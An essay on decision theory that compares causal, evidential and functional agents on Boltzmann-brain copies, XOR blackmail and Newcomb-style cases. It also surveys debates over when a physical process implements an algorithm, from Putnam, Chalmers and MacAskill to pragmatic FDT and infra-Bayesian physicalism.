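*B*<sub>a</sub> is the set of Boltzmann brains that take action *a* if and only if the agent does, including those that aren't exact copies of it. *P*(*b*) is the probability that brain *b* exists, *a*<sub>b</sub> is the fact that *b* takes action *a*, and *H*<sub>b</sub> is *b*'s happiness. The term *U*(*a*<sub>b</sub>) is again negligible for short-lived brains. The formula doesn't include the agent's credence about which brain it is, so the happiness of Boltzmann brains can dominate the agent's decision even when the agent is almost certain it isn't one.

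### Chocolate or exercise

Suppose an agent can eat chocolate or exercise. Choosing chocolate gives 1 unit of happiness at once to any copy that makes the choice. Exercise gives 10 units, but only later, so only the coupled copy lives to enjoy them. The agent expects *N* brief copies that last long enough to enjoy the chocolate. (A bare brain in empty space has no chocolate and no mouth, so its unit of happiness would have to come from anticipation.)

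The functional agent values chocolate at *N* + 1 and exercise at 10, so it prefers chocolate when *N* exceeds 9. The causal agent values chocolate at 1 regardless of where the agent is, and exercise at 10(1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>), so it prefers chocolate when *P*<sub>B</sub> exceeds 0.9. If the agent is equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 copies, then *P*<sub>B</sub> = *N*/(*N* + 1), which exceeds 0.9 exactly when *N* exceeds 9. Each of the causal agent's values is then the functional agent's value divided by *N* + 1, so the two agents always have the same preference.

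They reach this agreement with different preferences. The functional agent has to care about all its copies equally and add up their happiness, while the causal agent only has to care about its own happiness, whichever copy it turns out to be. Making the causal agent altruistic would change nothing, because its choice doesn't cause any other copy's pleasure.

If *N* is uncertain, the causal agent also needs SIA to match the functional agent's choice. Suppose a fair coin determines whether there are 40 brief copies or none, so *N* is 20 on average. The functional agent values chocolate at 21 and exercise at 10, so it chooses chocolate. With SIA, the causal agent's credence that it is a brief copy is 20/21, or about 0.95, so it makes the same choice. With SSA, this credence is ½ × 40/41, or about 0.49, so the causal agent values exercise at 5.12 and chooses it.

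Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) finds the same agreement in a larger problem. An altruist can help beings alive now or try to improve the distant future, but may be living in a simulation that will end before then. Tomasik supposes that there are one real Earth and three short simulations of it, and that the future is 6.5 times as large as the present. A causal altruist assigns a probability of one quarter to being on the real Earth, so the future counts for 6.5/4, or about 1.6 times as much as the present. An altruist who decides for all four copies counts the future once and the present four times, which gives the same ratio.

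Tomasik then adjusts the ratio for how hard the future is to influence and how intense its experiences may be. By his rough estimates, work on the distant future is still about ten million times as valuable as helping now. If there were no simulations, the factor would be 10<sup>31</sup> or more by the same estimates.

The causal and functional agents choose differently when the other brains decide as the agent does but have visibly different memories. The causal agent then knows it isn't one of them and exercises, while the functional agent still counts their pleasure. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use this difference to argue that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually follow the evidential or functional one. Their example is a Newcomb problem with doses of a life-saving drug in place of money. If many similar people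 elsewhere face similar boxes, one-boxing is evidence that they will all get more of the drug. This raises the stakes under evidential theory but not under causal theory, since one person's choice doesn't cause anyone else's.

To apply their argument to the chocolate, suppose an agent gives causal theory a credence of 90% and functional theory 10%, and adds up the values weighted by these credences. Causal theory favors exercise by 9 and functional theory favors chocolate by *N* − 9, so the weighted sum favors chocolate when 0.1(*N* − 9) is greater than 0.9 × 9, or when *N* exceeds 90. This assumes that a unit of value means the same in both theories, which MacAskill and colleagues recognize needs its own defense.

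### Which Boltzmann brains could benefit

*N* should include only copies that can benefit from their own decision. Under Armstrong's two conditions, a brain must last at least a second, and its decisions must cause what it experiences next. A brain that decides to be happy does not benefit if a random fluctuation immediately causes it pain.

Some cosmological models predict Boltzmann brains because observers can fluctuate out of a thermal bath (Carroll 2017, *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*). Armstrong distinguishes two ways such brains might form. In the first, a quantum fluctuation creates a brain and then removes it. He estimates that the probability of such a brain falls exponentially with its mass multiplied by its duration, so a brain that lasts two seconds is exactly as improbable as two unrelated brains that last one second each. It seems to follow that the first second does not cause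 the next, and that a long-lived brain of this kind is only a series of moments that happen to fit together. Armstrong is fairly confident that these brains are very short-lived, but less confident that they lack causality.

The second kind forms by *nucleation*. In a universe that dark energy expands forever, an object can occasionally appear out of empty space and then persist as ordinary matter. A brain formed this way can meet both conditions, because its decisions would affect its later experiences as usual. Nucleated brains are far rarer than quantum fluctuations, but their probability depends only on their mass, not on how long they last after forming.

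Armstrong therefore expected most of their experiences to occur in long-lived *Boltzmann simulations*, computers that form by chance and run minds for a very long time on a small store of energy. A reader found a mistake in this argument. Each extra kilogram of equipment reduces the object's probability by a factor of about *e* to the power 10<sup>69</sup>, and no plausible gain in lifespan offsets this. Most nucleated brains should therefore have no equipment and die in about a second, just long enough to count in *N*.

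A copy must also be conscious for its experiences to have value. On some theories, what a brain experiences depends partly on its surroundings, and a Boltzmann brain would feel nothing. *H*<sub>b</sub> would then be zero for every action, and the brain would be inert again.

### Termites and the letter

An agent might reason that it has a duty to be cheerful at all times, because its Boltzmann copies will then be cheerful too. *momentism ethics for boltzmann brains*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends enjoying the moment partly because your choice may be evidence of what infinitely many similar brains are choosing. Armstrong calls this kind of reasoning a standard error of evidential decision theory and compares it to the XOR blackmail problem.

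In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The homeowner receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

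An evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying means that she certainly has no termites and refusing means that she certainly does. Causal and functional agents refuse because neither the payment nor the policy of paying affects whether there are termites. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) shows this by listing the four combinations of letter and termites, only two of which are possible under each policy.

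| Policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The policy determines only which homeowners get the letter. If the prior probability of termites is *p*, a homeowner whose policy is to pay loses an extra (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on average and prevents no damage. Yudkowsky notes in *termite dilemma* that the letter is a free warning for someone who refuses to pay.

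### Controlling copies and selecting them

Suppose 100 short-lived brains have all your memories up to this moment. In the next instant, 40 of them feel content and 60 feel gloomy, by chance. If you cheer up, the 40 content brains still match you, and if you mope, the 60 gloomy ones do. Your choice determines which brains are your copies, but it doesn't change how many of the 100 are content.

An evidential agent does not necessarily make this mistake. If it cares about the happiness of all 100 brains, and its choice is no evidence about how many are content, it has no reason to cheer up for their sake. It makes the mistake if it first learns that it has many Boltzmann copies that will match it in everything, including its next mood. Cheering up is then evidence that many brains are happy, just as paying after receiving the letter is evidence that the house is sound.

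Now suppose the 100 brains start with your program and your input, then run for a second according to ordinary physics. Their starting states make them your copies before anyone has chosen anything. If your algorithm returns "cheer up" on this input, all 100 become content, and if it returns "mope", none do. In this case, an agent that cares about them has a reason to cheer up.

The difference is whether the brains at stake can be identified without mentioning the choice. Armstrong's causality condition ensures that they can, because it requires the brain's experience to result from its decision. The earlier test of overwriting one output at a time gives the same result. Changing a brief copy's output from "exercise" to "chocolate" changes total happiness by 1, which is the copy's importance weight, compared with 9 for the coupled copy. In a brain whose moments are unconnected, overwriting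 the decision would not change the next moment.

The "if and only if" in Armstrong's functional formula should therefore be read to mean that *B*<sub>a</sub> contains only brains that would have chosen differently if your algorithm had returned something else. In the first case, *B*<sub>a</sub> is empty when *a* is cheering up. The 40 content brains do cheer up, as you do, but they would have done so whatever your algorithm returned. Including them would count their happiness as a result of your choice, which repeats the evidential mistake.

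Armstrong concludes that people, who seldom choose their moods by functional decision theory, should make themselves happy for the sake of Boltzmann brains only while they are thinking about this problem as altruistic functional agents. Becoming more cheerful in general, becoming more altruistic, or training themselves to cheer up more easily would only change which brains resemble them. A person's decision can at most determine that another brain makes itself as happy as it can, and how happy that is depends on how the brain formed.

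### Whether the largest group makes a difference

A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that an altruistic functional agent should think happy thoughts all the time, even when it isn't thinking about Boltzmann brains. The commenter argued that simple algorithms occur in more Boltzmann brains than complicated ones, and that you are probably running one of the simpler algorithms. Some brains will choose each option whatever you do, but your choice controls what the largest group chooses.

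This claim is right about groups of brains that run the same algorithm. If 70 of 100 brains run yours and have the same input, your choice determines the mood of all 70. But the group doesn't have to be the largest. If there were only 5 such brains, your choice would still determine their moods, though less would be at stake. If each brain is a series of unconnected moments, you have no more control over a large group than a small one.

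The premise about simplicity is also doubtful, because a fluctuation doesn't assemble a brain from a short description of its program. On Armstrong's estimates, a brain's mass affects its probability far more than its organisation does. The commenter foresaw this and suggested that, among brains of equal mass, those with higher entropy are more common, so "higher-entropy" could replace "simpler". But a higher-entropy brain is more disordered, so it is less likely to carry out any algorithm reliably. Another commenter objects that true and false thoughts are equally probable in a Boltzmann brain, so few such brains would be rational enough to follow the argument.

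The case for being cheerful *all* the time is stronger for an ideal agent than for a person. An updateless agent's policy applies to every brain that runs its algorithm, including those whose inputs have nothing to do with cosmology. If there are enough such brains and cheerfulness interferes little with the agent's other goals, it should be cheerful all the time. A person's everyday mood usually isn't the result of such a policy, so Armstrong's narrower advice seems correct for people.

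### Total, average and selfish preferences

The conclusion about chocolate and exercise also depends on how the agent values its copies. Armstrong's work on Sleeping Beauty covers agents that add up or average their copies' winnings, as well as two kinds of selfish agent. A *physically selfish* agent cares only about its own body, so it doesn't value a world where only its duplicate exists. A *psychologically selfish* agent also doesn't care about a duplicate that exists alongside it, but if only one of the two exists, it cares about that one, whichever it is.

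The table applies these preferences to the chocolate problem, first with exactly 20 brief copies and then with the coin flip that produces either 40 or none. Each entry gives the value of chocolate followed by the value of exercise, judged in advance and assuming that all the copies make the same choice. The selfish agents do not know which copy they will be.

| What the agent cares about | Exactly 20 brief copies | 40 or none, by a fair coin |
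|---|---|---|
| Total happiness of its copies | 21 and 10: chocolate | 21 and 10: chocolate |
| Average happiness of its copies | 1 and 0.48: chocolate | 1 and 5.12: exercise |
| Itself, physically selfish | 1 and 0.48: chocolate | 0.51 and 0.24: chocolate |
| Itself, psychologically selfish | 1 and 0.48: chocolate | 1 and 5.12: exercise |
| The coupled copy only | 1 and 10: exercise | 1 and 10: exercise |

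When the number of copies is known, averaging divides the values of both options by 21 and leaves their order unchanged. When a coin determines the number, the averaging agent gives the 41 copies in one world no more total weight than the single copy in the other, so it chooses exercise. It assigns the options the same values as the causal agent with SSA does, which agrees with Armstrong's finding that averagers bet like halfers.

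As with Beauty's coupon, including bystanders can change the agent's decision. An averaging agent that includes 15 bystanders in each world still exercises, but with 16 it eats the chocolate.

Chocolate can be the better choice even for a selfish agent, because an agent that might be a brief copy has reason to take its pleasure now. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable notion, since an agent that could change its definition of "self" would have reason to do so.

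An agent that cares only about the coupled copy will exercise no matter how many brief copies there are. A less extreme agent might give each brief copy a weight *k* between 0 and 1, and would then choose chocolate once *N*, the number of brief copies, exceeds 9/*k*. If *k* is 0.01, the agent chooses chocolate only when there are more than 900 brief copies.

All these totals count the same pleasure once for each brain that has it. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises the question of whether they should, using the example of 100 identical simulations of humanity that never communicate or diverge. If identical experiences count only once, the chocolate is worth 1 in total and exercise is the better choice for every *N*. But then copying a brain in severe pain would add no further pain, and there would be no moral objection to making the copy, which is hard to accept.

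## What makes a physical process a copy of the algorithm

Any way of counting or weighting copies assumes that we can tell which physical processes run the agent's algorithm. In the examples so far, this was mostly stipulated. Some critics of FDT think there is often no fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm.

### Two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people in the foreign country put a minus sign on positive numbers and leave negative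 ones unmarked, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there are really only two physical processes, and that no deeper fact makes one description right.

He infers that FDT gives no definite advice even when a predictor simulates the agent. On one reading of the symbols in the predictor's machine, she ran the agent's algorithm and FDT recommends taking one box, but on another reading she ran something else and FDT recommends taking both.

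I don't need to settle the reading, however, to see what the agent should do in a simple case.

Suppose *S* signals *leave* with +1 and *press* with −1, and the predictor's machine reverses every sign. The predictor knows this, so she pays the $1,000,000 when her machine shows −1. The owner therefore gets the money if *S* returns *leave* and not if it returns *press*, whether or not we call the predictor's program the same algorithm as *S*. The agent needs to know how the payment depends on its answer, and the choice of symbols doesn't affect that.

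MacAskill's example of the US economy is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are usually many such mappings. Under one of them, some process in the economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If so, supposing that the algorithm returned a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different. That difference could matter more than everything in the boxes, even though it is plainly irrelevant to the choice.

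Oesterheld's doubt is more general, since he sees no way to test whether any process implements an algorithm. His example of merge sort and insertion sort, which return the same results by different steps, also shows that "the same algorithm" can mean either the same results or the same steps. A process could be a copy of the agent for predicting its choice but not for adding up its happiness.

### One process, many computations

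The worry about the economy goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. John Searle made the idea famous by remarking that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) illustrates Putnam's argument with a system that passes through eight different states, one each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. If we label the states "1" and "0" in alternation, the system produces 10101010. If we label the first four "1" and the last four "0", the same system produces 11110000. Some labelling yields each of the 256 possible strings of eight digits, and nothing in the system favours one labelling over another.

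On this liberal view, the wall behind the robot also runs *S* on *X*. But to find labels under which it does, someone has to work out how *S* runs and then match the wall's states to the steps. If *S* had returned something else, the labels would have been different but the wall would have been the same, so an agent that cared about the wall would have no reason to choose differently.

Many philosophers have replied to Putnam by restricting which mappings count. Hemmo and Shenker report that some require the right causal structure, some the right dispositions or mechanisms, and others the right behaviour in circumstances that never arise. These restrictions may exclude the wall, but Hemmo and Shenker consider it uncontroversial that some fairly simple systems still run more than one computation at once.

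The function a logic gate computes can depend on how we label its voltages. Suppose a gate's output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If high means 1, the gate computes AND. If high means 0, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. The gate gives the correct output for all four combinations of inputs under either labelling, so the ambiguity remains even if we require it to respond correctly to inputs other than the ones it actually receives.

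Hemmo and Shenker argue that using the gate's surroundings to select the right labelling, for instance because the gate is part of a machine that adds, leads to an endless regress. The surroundings are physical too, so we can group their states in just as many ways, and something further would have to select a grouping for them. On their account, we see a laptop as running one particular program because we are physical systems sensitive to some of its features and not to others.

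If they are right, wiring the gate to a robot's arm won't settle what the gate computes. But an agent can make a decision without knowing this, because its goals already determine which physical differences matter. The owner either receives $1,000 or doesn't, however we label the voltages. The regress stops at the agent's values, although, as Slepnev pointed out about paperclips, its designers must then specify those values in physical terms.

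(One formal attempt to define which computations a world runs, Vanessa Kosoy's bridge transform, avoids leaving the labels to an interpreter.)

### Whether a replay computes anything

David Chalmers argued in 1996 that Putnam's labels fit only one history. To implement a program, he argued, a system must also be one that *would* have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received another input. This is the restriction that bears most directly on replays. Chalmers found that even this was too weak for simple automata without inputs, because a rock containing a clock and a dial could satisfy it for every such automaton. He therefore considered programs whose states have many components, and required a separate part of the system for each component. A rock is unlikely to meet that condition for a program as complicated as *S*.

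A replay fails for a simpler reason: no other input could change it. On Chalmers's account, the technician's playback therefore doesn't run *S*.

Tim Maudlin had already used this requirement to argue against computational theories of consciousness in 1989. In the robot's case, suppose a playback device repeats the robot's states on *X* and can do nothing else. An engineer then attaches a working computer and a switch that would give the computer control if the input were anything other than *X*. The device would now respond correctly to every input, so it seems to qualify as running *S*. But the input is *X*, so the switch never trips and the computer stays idle. If the engineer jams the switch, the device no longer qualifies, though every event in the playback is unchanged. Maudlin found it incredible that whether a process is conscious could depend on idle parts. One can conclude that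 computation isn't enough for consciousness, accept that idle parts matter, or count the playback alone as a computation.

An agent can work out what its choice affects without picking one of these. Whether the device can handle other inputs matters only if someone might give it other inputs. For the choice on *X*, the agent needs to know whether the device's output would have been different if *S* had returned something else on *X*. A process can pass either test without passing the other.

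| Process | Could a different input change its output? | Does its output depend on what *S* returns on *X*? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, or a fresh run of *S* | Yes | Yes |
| A playback of the robot's run | No | Yes, through the recorded run |
| A table of answers that someone filled in by running *S* on every input | Yes | Yes, through the runs that filled it |
| An unrelated program that happens to agree with *S* on *X* | Yes | No |
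| A lamp that always shows *leave* | No | No |

The playback computes nothing new, but its last frame shows what *S* returned, and someone may act on it. Suppose there is no predictor, and an insurer watches the playback the day after the robot acts and pays the owner $600 if the last frame shows *leave*. The playback is then no longer inert. Pressing the button still earns the owner $1,000, which is $400 more than leaving it alone, so *S* should return *press*.

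A functional agent gets this right whether or not it regards the playback as an instance, since it compares the two outcomes as wholes. A causal agent can get it wrong. If it is sure that it is the robot, it reasons that leaving the button loses $1,000 and causes a recording that earns $600, so it presses. But suppose it gives a credence of one half to being the playback. As the playback, it would gain the owner $600 by showing *leave*. The apparent advantage of leaving is then

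$$\tfrac12(600-1{,}000)+\tfrac12\cdot 600=100$$

and it leaves the button alone, at a cost of $400. It has counted the insurer's payment twice, once as an effect of the robot's choice and once as an effect of the playback's.

If the insurer instead runs *S* afresh on *X*, the robot's output doesn't cause the new run's result. The causal agent's sum is then ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 600 = −200, so it presses. A causal agent can therefore safely include fresh runs among the instances it might be, but it should leave out replays of its own run, because it has already counted their effects.

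### Boxes, transcripts and an asteroid

Abram Demski proposes using decision theory to determine what counts as an instance. Such a theory already has to specify which things depend on the agent's decision, and Demski can't imagine what else could determine where the agent is. He also notes that a robot would run equivalent code whether it treated a number as its probability of being a certain instance or as how much it cared about that instance. If the two play the same role in the robot's thinking, he sees little reason to distinguish them.

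Chris Leong, who debated the proposal with him on LessWrong, calls this view naive functionalism. Leong would keep decision theory separate from the theory of consciousness, so that people who disagree about consciousness can still use the same decision theory. He also thinks the view has absurd consequences. Suppose a predictor truthfully tells you that a box will give the same answer as you, and the box contains only a circuit that always shows "true" or one that always shows "false". From your point of view, the box's output is linked to yours, which would seem to make the box an instance of you. If the predictor also linked the box to somebody else who faces a completely different problem, one trivial circuit would be having the experiences of two people.

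Demski replied that his claim is weaker. He says that anything linked to him in this way has him somewhere in its computation, including its past. For example, a transcript of a conversation isn't conscious, but he had to say the words before they could appear in it. Leong answered that the box doesn't have you in its past, though the predictor does.

Demski then asked how anyone would set up this situation. If the predictor simulates you and then picks a box that agrees with you, you are one of the causes of her choice of box. Making her less accurate doesn't help the objection much. If you can tell what she will guess, you learn nothing about your choice from her guess. If you can't, she must know something about you that you don't, perhaps because she has watched you make similar decisions.

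Suppose the predictor owns an old box that always shows *press* and a new one that always shows *leave*, and puts on the table whichever one shows what *S* returns. If a clerk pays the robot's owner $10,000 when the box on the table shows *leave*, then *S* should return *leave*. If the clerk instead pays according to what the old box shows, nothing *S* returns can affect the payment. Neither box is an instance of *S*, but the predictor's choice between them depends on *S*, as the list of labels did in the case of the wall.

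Leong next added someone who checks the predictor's program for you, so that you never see the part that chooses between boxes. Demski developed this into a case that troubled him, in which a predictor you have good reason to trust tells you that the direction you are about to turn your head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a particular asteroid. It is hard to believe that the asteroid has you in its past. Demski suspects that she predicted your movement first and then looked for a suitable asteroid, or for an equation that would make one fit. But you now know which asteroid and equation she chose, so on your evidence the orbit differs depending on whether you turn left or right. Demski wondered which sense of "varies with" should require a copy of him in a thing's past.

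The brains that merely happened to match your mood suggest an answer. Turning your head won't make the asteroid miss the Earth. If your algorithm had returned "right" instead of "left", the predictor would have named a different asteroid or a different equation, and this asteroid would have stayed on its course. Only her announcement depends on you. Demski's position leaves room for this answer, since he says that in awkward cases he could narrow what depends on the agent instead of widening what counts as the agent. But then his account of what counts as an instance of the algorithm is only as good as his account of what depends on the agent.

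### Supposing that a function returned something else

Schwarz doubts that there is a workable account of dependence. He objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good models for supposing, as an FDT agent must, that a mathematical function has a value it does not have. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If *S* in fact returns *leave*, then supposing that it returns *press* implies both that the predictor's account is empty and that it is full.

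He also asks whether we can suppose that FDT has a different output for one problem while holding its output for other problems fixed. This matters in his example Procreation, where having a child would make you miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you are glad to exist. Schwarz concludes that under FDT you should have the child, and that followers of FDT therefore have much worse lives in this case than causal agents do.

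The example depends on treating your father's decision as another output of the same function. But he had different memories and probably different beliefs, and both are inputs to the function in the formula for FDT. On a strict reading, then, he was not an instance of your algorithm on your input. He counts as one only on a looser reading, which also includes anyone else who ever followed FDT in a similar situation. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how similar the situation must be, so you can't use their theory to decide whether to have the child.

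jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, goes further than Schwarz. Consider a standard theory of arithmetic, which can prove what any program returns if the program halts and returns something. A "computational logical counterfactual" is a supposition that a program returns an output it does not return, or halts when it does not, or the like. jessicata argues that there are no such counterfactuals to discover, that FDT can't do without them, and that it is therefore ill-defined. The objection applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's specific rule and not to UDT or to purely evidential theories.

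Demski agrees that the problem is serious but doubts that other theories escape it. In his reply to MacAskill, he argued that causal counterfactuals must also be mathematical because physics is mathematics, but he later withdrew this argument. His other points are stronger. An evidential agent that can prove what it will do also has to make sense of options it won't take. And a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself would probably find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that two separate computers are involved.

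On the calculators, Demski says that he already needs a fact about which computations are running, both to reason about which observer he is and to decide whether an organism is suffering. He accepts that a good account of this must not imply that every process runs every algorithm, and he doesn't have such an account. He also suggests that what depends on a decision may be partly subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. This would make MacAskill's indeterminacy less worrying, though an agent would still need some way to judge what depends on its decision.

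### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from 2026, *pragmatic FDT*, gives up on defining algorithmic identity and asks what an agent can do without it. Two functions *f* and *g* match if one can relabel the inputs and outputs of *f* to get *g*. With φ<sub>in</sub> and φ<sub>out</sub> for the two relabellings,

$$g(\varphi_{\mathrm{in}}(x))=\varphi_{\mathrm{out}}(f(x))$$

For MacAskill's calculators, φ<sub>in</sub> leaves every sum unchanged and φ<sub>out</sub> adds a minus sign or removes one. The calculators therefore match, whatever the minus sign means in the second calculator's country. A match can also be partial. Two thermostats with different circuits can turn on the heating under the same conditions and have nothing else in common, and that one similarity may be all an agent needs to know about.

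The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out what a causal agent would do and how much utility that agent would expect. This is the baseline.
2. It searches the world for processes that probably match its own decision process.
3. For each candidate match, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility, assuming that if the match is real, choosing a policy also sets the relabelled policy in the matching process. It allows for the probability that there is no match, in which case the world behaves as the causal agent expects.
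4. A match is *exploitable* if its best policy beats the baseline. The agent acts on the exploitable match with the highest expected utility, or does what the causal agent would do if it has found none.

An agent can search for copies of its algorithm using ordinary methods. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest to recognise, followed by the same code on another machine. Different programs for the same task also count, so merge sort and insertion sort match even though their steps differ. If the agent can't look inside a process, it can test the process on many inputs and look for one where the output differs from its own algorithm's. If someone claims to be a predictor, the agent can check her record and run randomised trials to see whether her predictions depend on people's decisions or only on some trait that usually accompanies them.

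In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the predictor's model matches the agent, and *b* the probability a causal agent would give to the opaque box being full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *b* × $1,000,000, while the baseline is *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The match is exploitable if

$$p(1-b)>\frac{1}{1000}$$

so with *b* at one half, the agent takes one box when *p* exceeds 1/500.

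If we apply the steps literally, an agent that has one-boxed successfully thousands of times may, oddly, start taking both boxes. It has learned that its box is nearly always full, so its *b* may rise above 0.999, and then the condition fails even if *p* is 1. This happens because the baseline is the causal agent's own estimate, which ignores the match. If the agent also used the match to value two-boxing, it would one-box whenever *p* exceeded 1/1000, whatever *b* was. The proposal seems to need this repair, which doesn't affect its treatment of copies.

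### What the demand for exploitability does

A sealed simulation matches the robot perfectly, but acting on the match gains the owner nothing. The match is therefore not exploitable, and the pragmatic agent ignores it. The same is true of a million sealed simulations, and of a Boltzmann brain that might fall apart before completing the computation. The updateless agent counts all of these and finds that they cancel out, while the pragmatic agent has no reason to look for them.

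As before, this changes if the agent cares how its copies feel. In the choice between chocolate and exercise, exercise has a baseline value of 10 units. A match with 20 brief copies makes chocolate worth 21, so the agent can exploit the match.

But a match can also be unexploitable when the copy's choice has a large effect on the outcome. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, though each could safely catch a hare alone. Suppose you face a copy of yourself, and a causal agent in your position would already hunt the stag. Your copy's choice matters a great deal to you, but knowing that it matches yours gives you no better option than hunting the stag, as the causal agent would. Exploitability therefore measures whether a match is worth acting on, not whether the copy has an effect.

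The search must also cover groups. If the predictor follows the majority of three simulations and the causal baseline is that everyone takes both boxes, a match with any one simulation is not exploitable, but a match with all three is.

### Whether this answers MacAskill

Pragmatic FDT deals well with the calculators and has a reasonable reply about the economy. Nobody has proposed a match between a person's brain and the US economy that the person could use. The agent must have the relabelling before it chooses and know what would correspond to each option, so one drawn up afterwards isn't enough. Putnam's labels for the wall fit a single history, so the agent can't use them to work out what the wall would do if the agent chose differently.

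It also softens the sharp jumps that MacAskill finds implausible. He imagines a predictor who gradually becomes more primitive until she is only a link in a chain of causes. At some point, a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from one box to two. In pragmatic FDT, the agent's probability of a match can fall gradually, and the advantage of one-boxing falls with it. The action still changes abruptly at the threshold, but the two actions are about equally good there. Demski similarly replied to MacAskill that any agent that maximises expected utility will switch when one option becomes very slightly better than another.

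MacAskill's other examples show where the proposal still relies on judgment. If the predictor goes only by whether people are Scottish or English, the agent finds no match, because its decision can't change its nationality, and it takes both boxes. It does the same when the predictor goes by a gene that accompanies two-boxing 99.9% of the time, which the proposal justifies on the grounds that nobody has seen the gene change with the decision. But nobody has seen a completed simulation change with a later decision either. The agent has to infer that the simulation would have been different, from tests on other inputs and from its knowledge of how simulations work. The third step, in which choosing a policy "also sets" the policy of the matching process, therefore uses the same kind of supposition that Schwarz and jessicata object to. The proposal fixes in advance what the agent may vary and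 how far it may reason from there, so the agent should stop before it reaches a contradiction. This is a sensible engineering precaution, but it doesn't explain the supposition.

The proposal also makes the list of relevant copies depend on how good the agent is at finding them. Two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because only one has found a match. An agent that can tell whether it is in a simulation can do even better by taking one box there and both boxes in reality. Its simulation then returns *one-box* and the agent returns *two-box*, but both correctly run the same algorithm on different inputs.

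## A formal theory in which a computation counts wherever it runs

An agent following pragmatic FDT ignores a matching process unless the agent can exploit the match. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2021, takes nearly the opposite approach. It gives a mathematical test for whether a physical universe runs a given program. A program that passes the test counts as running, wherever it runs and whether or not its output affects anything.

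Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that needs no bridge hypotheses, which are rules for translating a physical description of the world into the agent's observations. As Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the laws of physics may be simple, but a rule that translates quantum fields into the pixels of one particular camera is extremely complicated. An agent that describes the world from behind its own camera can also take absurd ideas seriously. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, so that every pixel goes black. The agent can describe this event very simply, so supposing that a constant of nature changes whenever it happens adds little complexity. For a physicist, a towel on a camera is nothing special, and a law that mentioned it would be extremely contrived.

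Kosoy's agent describes the universe from the outside, then finds itself by looking for places where the universe runs the agent's source code. It expects to observe the inputs the code receives there.

### Sets of probability distributions

An agent inside the universe can't hold a complete model of it, because the model would have to include the agent and everything the agent is modelling. The truth may therefore not be among its hypotheses, and ordinary Bayesian learning can then go wrong. In Kosoy's example, an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule that the agent could learn, but none of its hypotheses fits the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent may never learn the rule for the even days, because its errors about the odd days distort its updates.

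*Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory of learning that Kosoy and Appel build on, represents an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. For example, suppose all it knows about a coin is that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails has an expected value of at least 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $5 = $1, so the agent accepts it. Uncertainty that has no single probability is called *Knightian*. An agent can have Knightian uncertainty about what happens on odd-numbered days and still learn the rule for what happens on even-numbered days.

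### From a belief to a list of running programs

A hypothesis in the theory is a joint belief about computation and physics. Let Γ be the set of *computational universes*, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one of them gives the correct outputs, but the agent may not know which. Let Φ be the set of possible physical universes, each described as a complete history. One hypothesis may describe histories in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. The belief, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs (*y*, *x*), with *y* from Γ and *x* from Φ. (For technical reasons the probabilities may also add up to less than one.)

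The *bridge transform* turns this belief into one about which programs are running. It adds a third item, α, a set of physically indistinguishable computational universes. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the physical world determines that output and the program is running. If the output differs between members, nothing physical depends on which output is correct.

A distribution θ over triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions. It gives probability only to triples in which *y* is a member of α, and it survives every way of replacing the outputs. To test a replacement rule *s*, which maps each computational universe to some computational universe, one changes *y* to *s*(*y*), deletes the triple if *s*(*y*) lies outside α, and then ignores α. What remains is

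$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\substack{(y,\alpha)\,:\; s(y)=y',\; y'\in\alpha}}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

and it must be in Θ for every *s*. In other words, one may change any computational fact that the physical world hasn't settled, and the result must still be something the agent considers possible.

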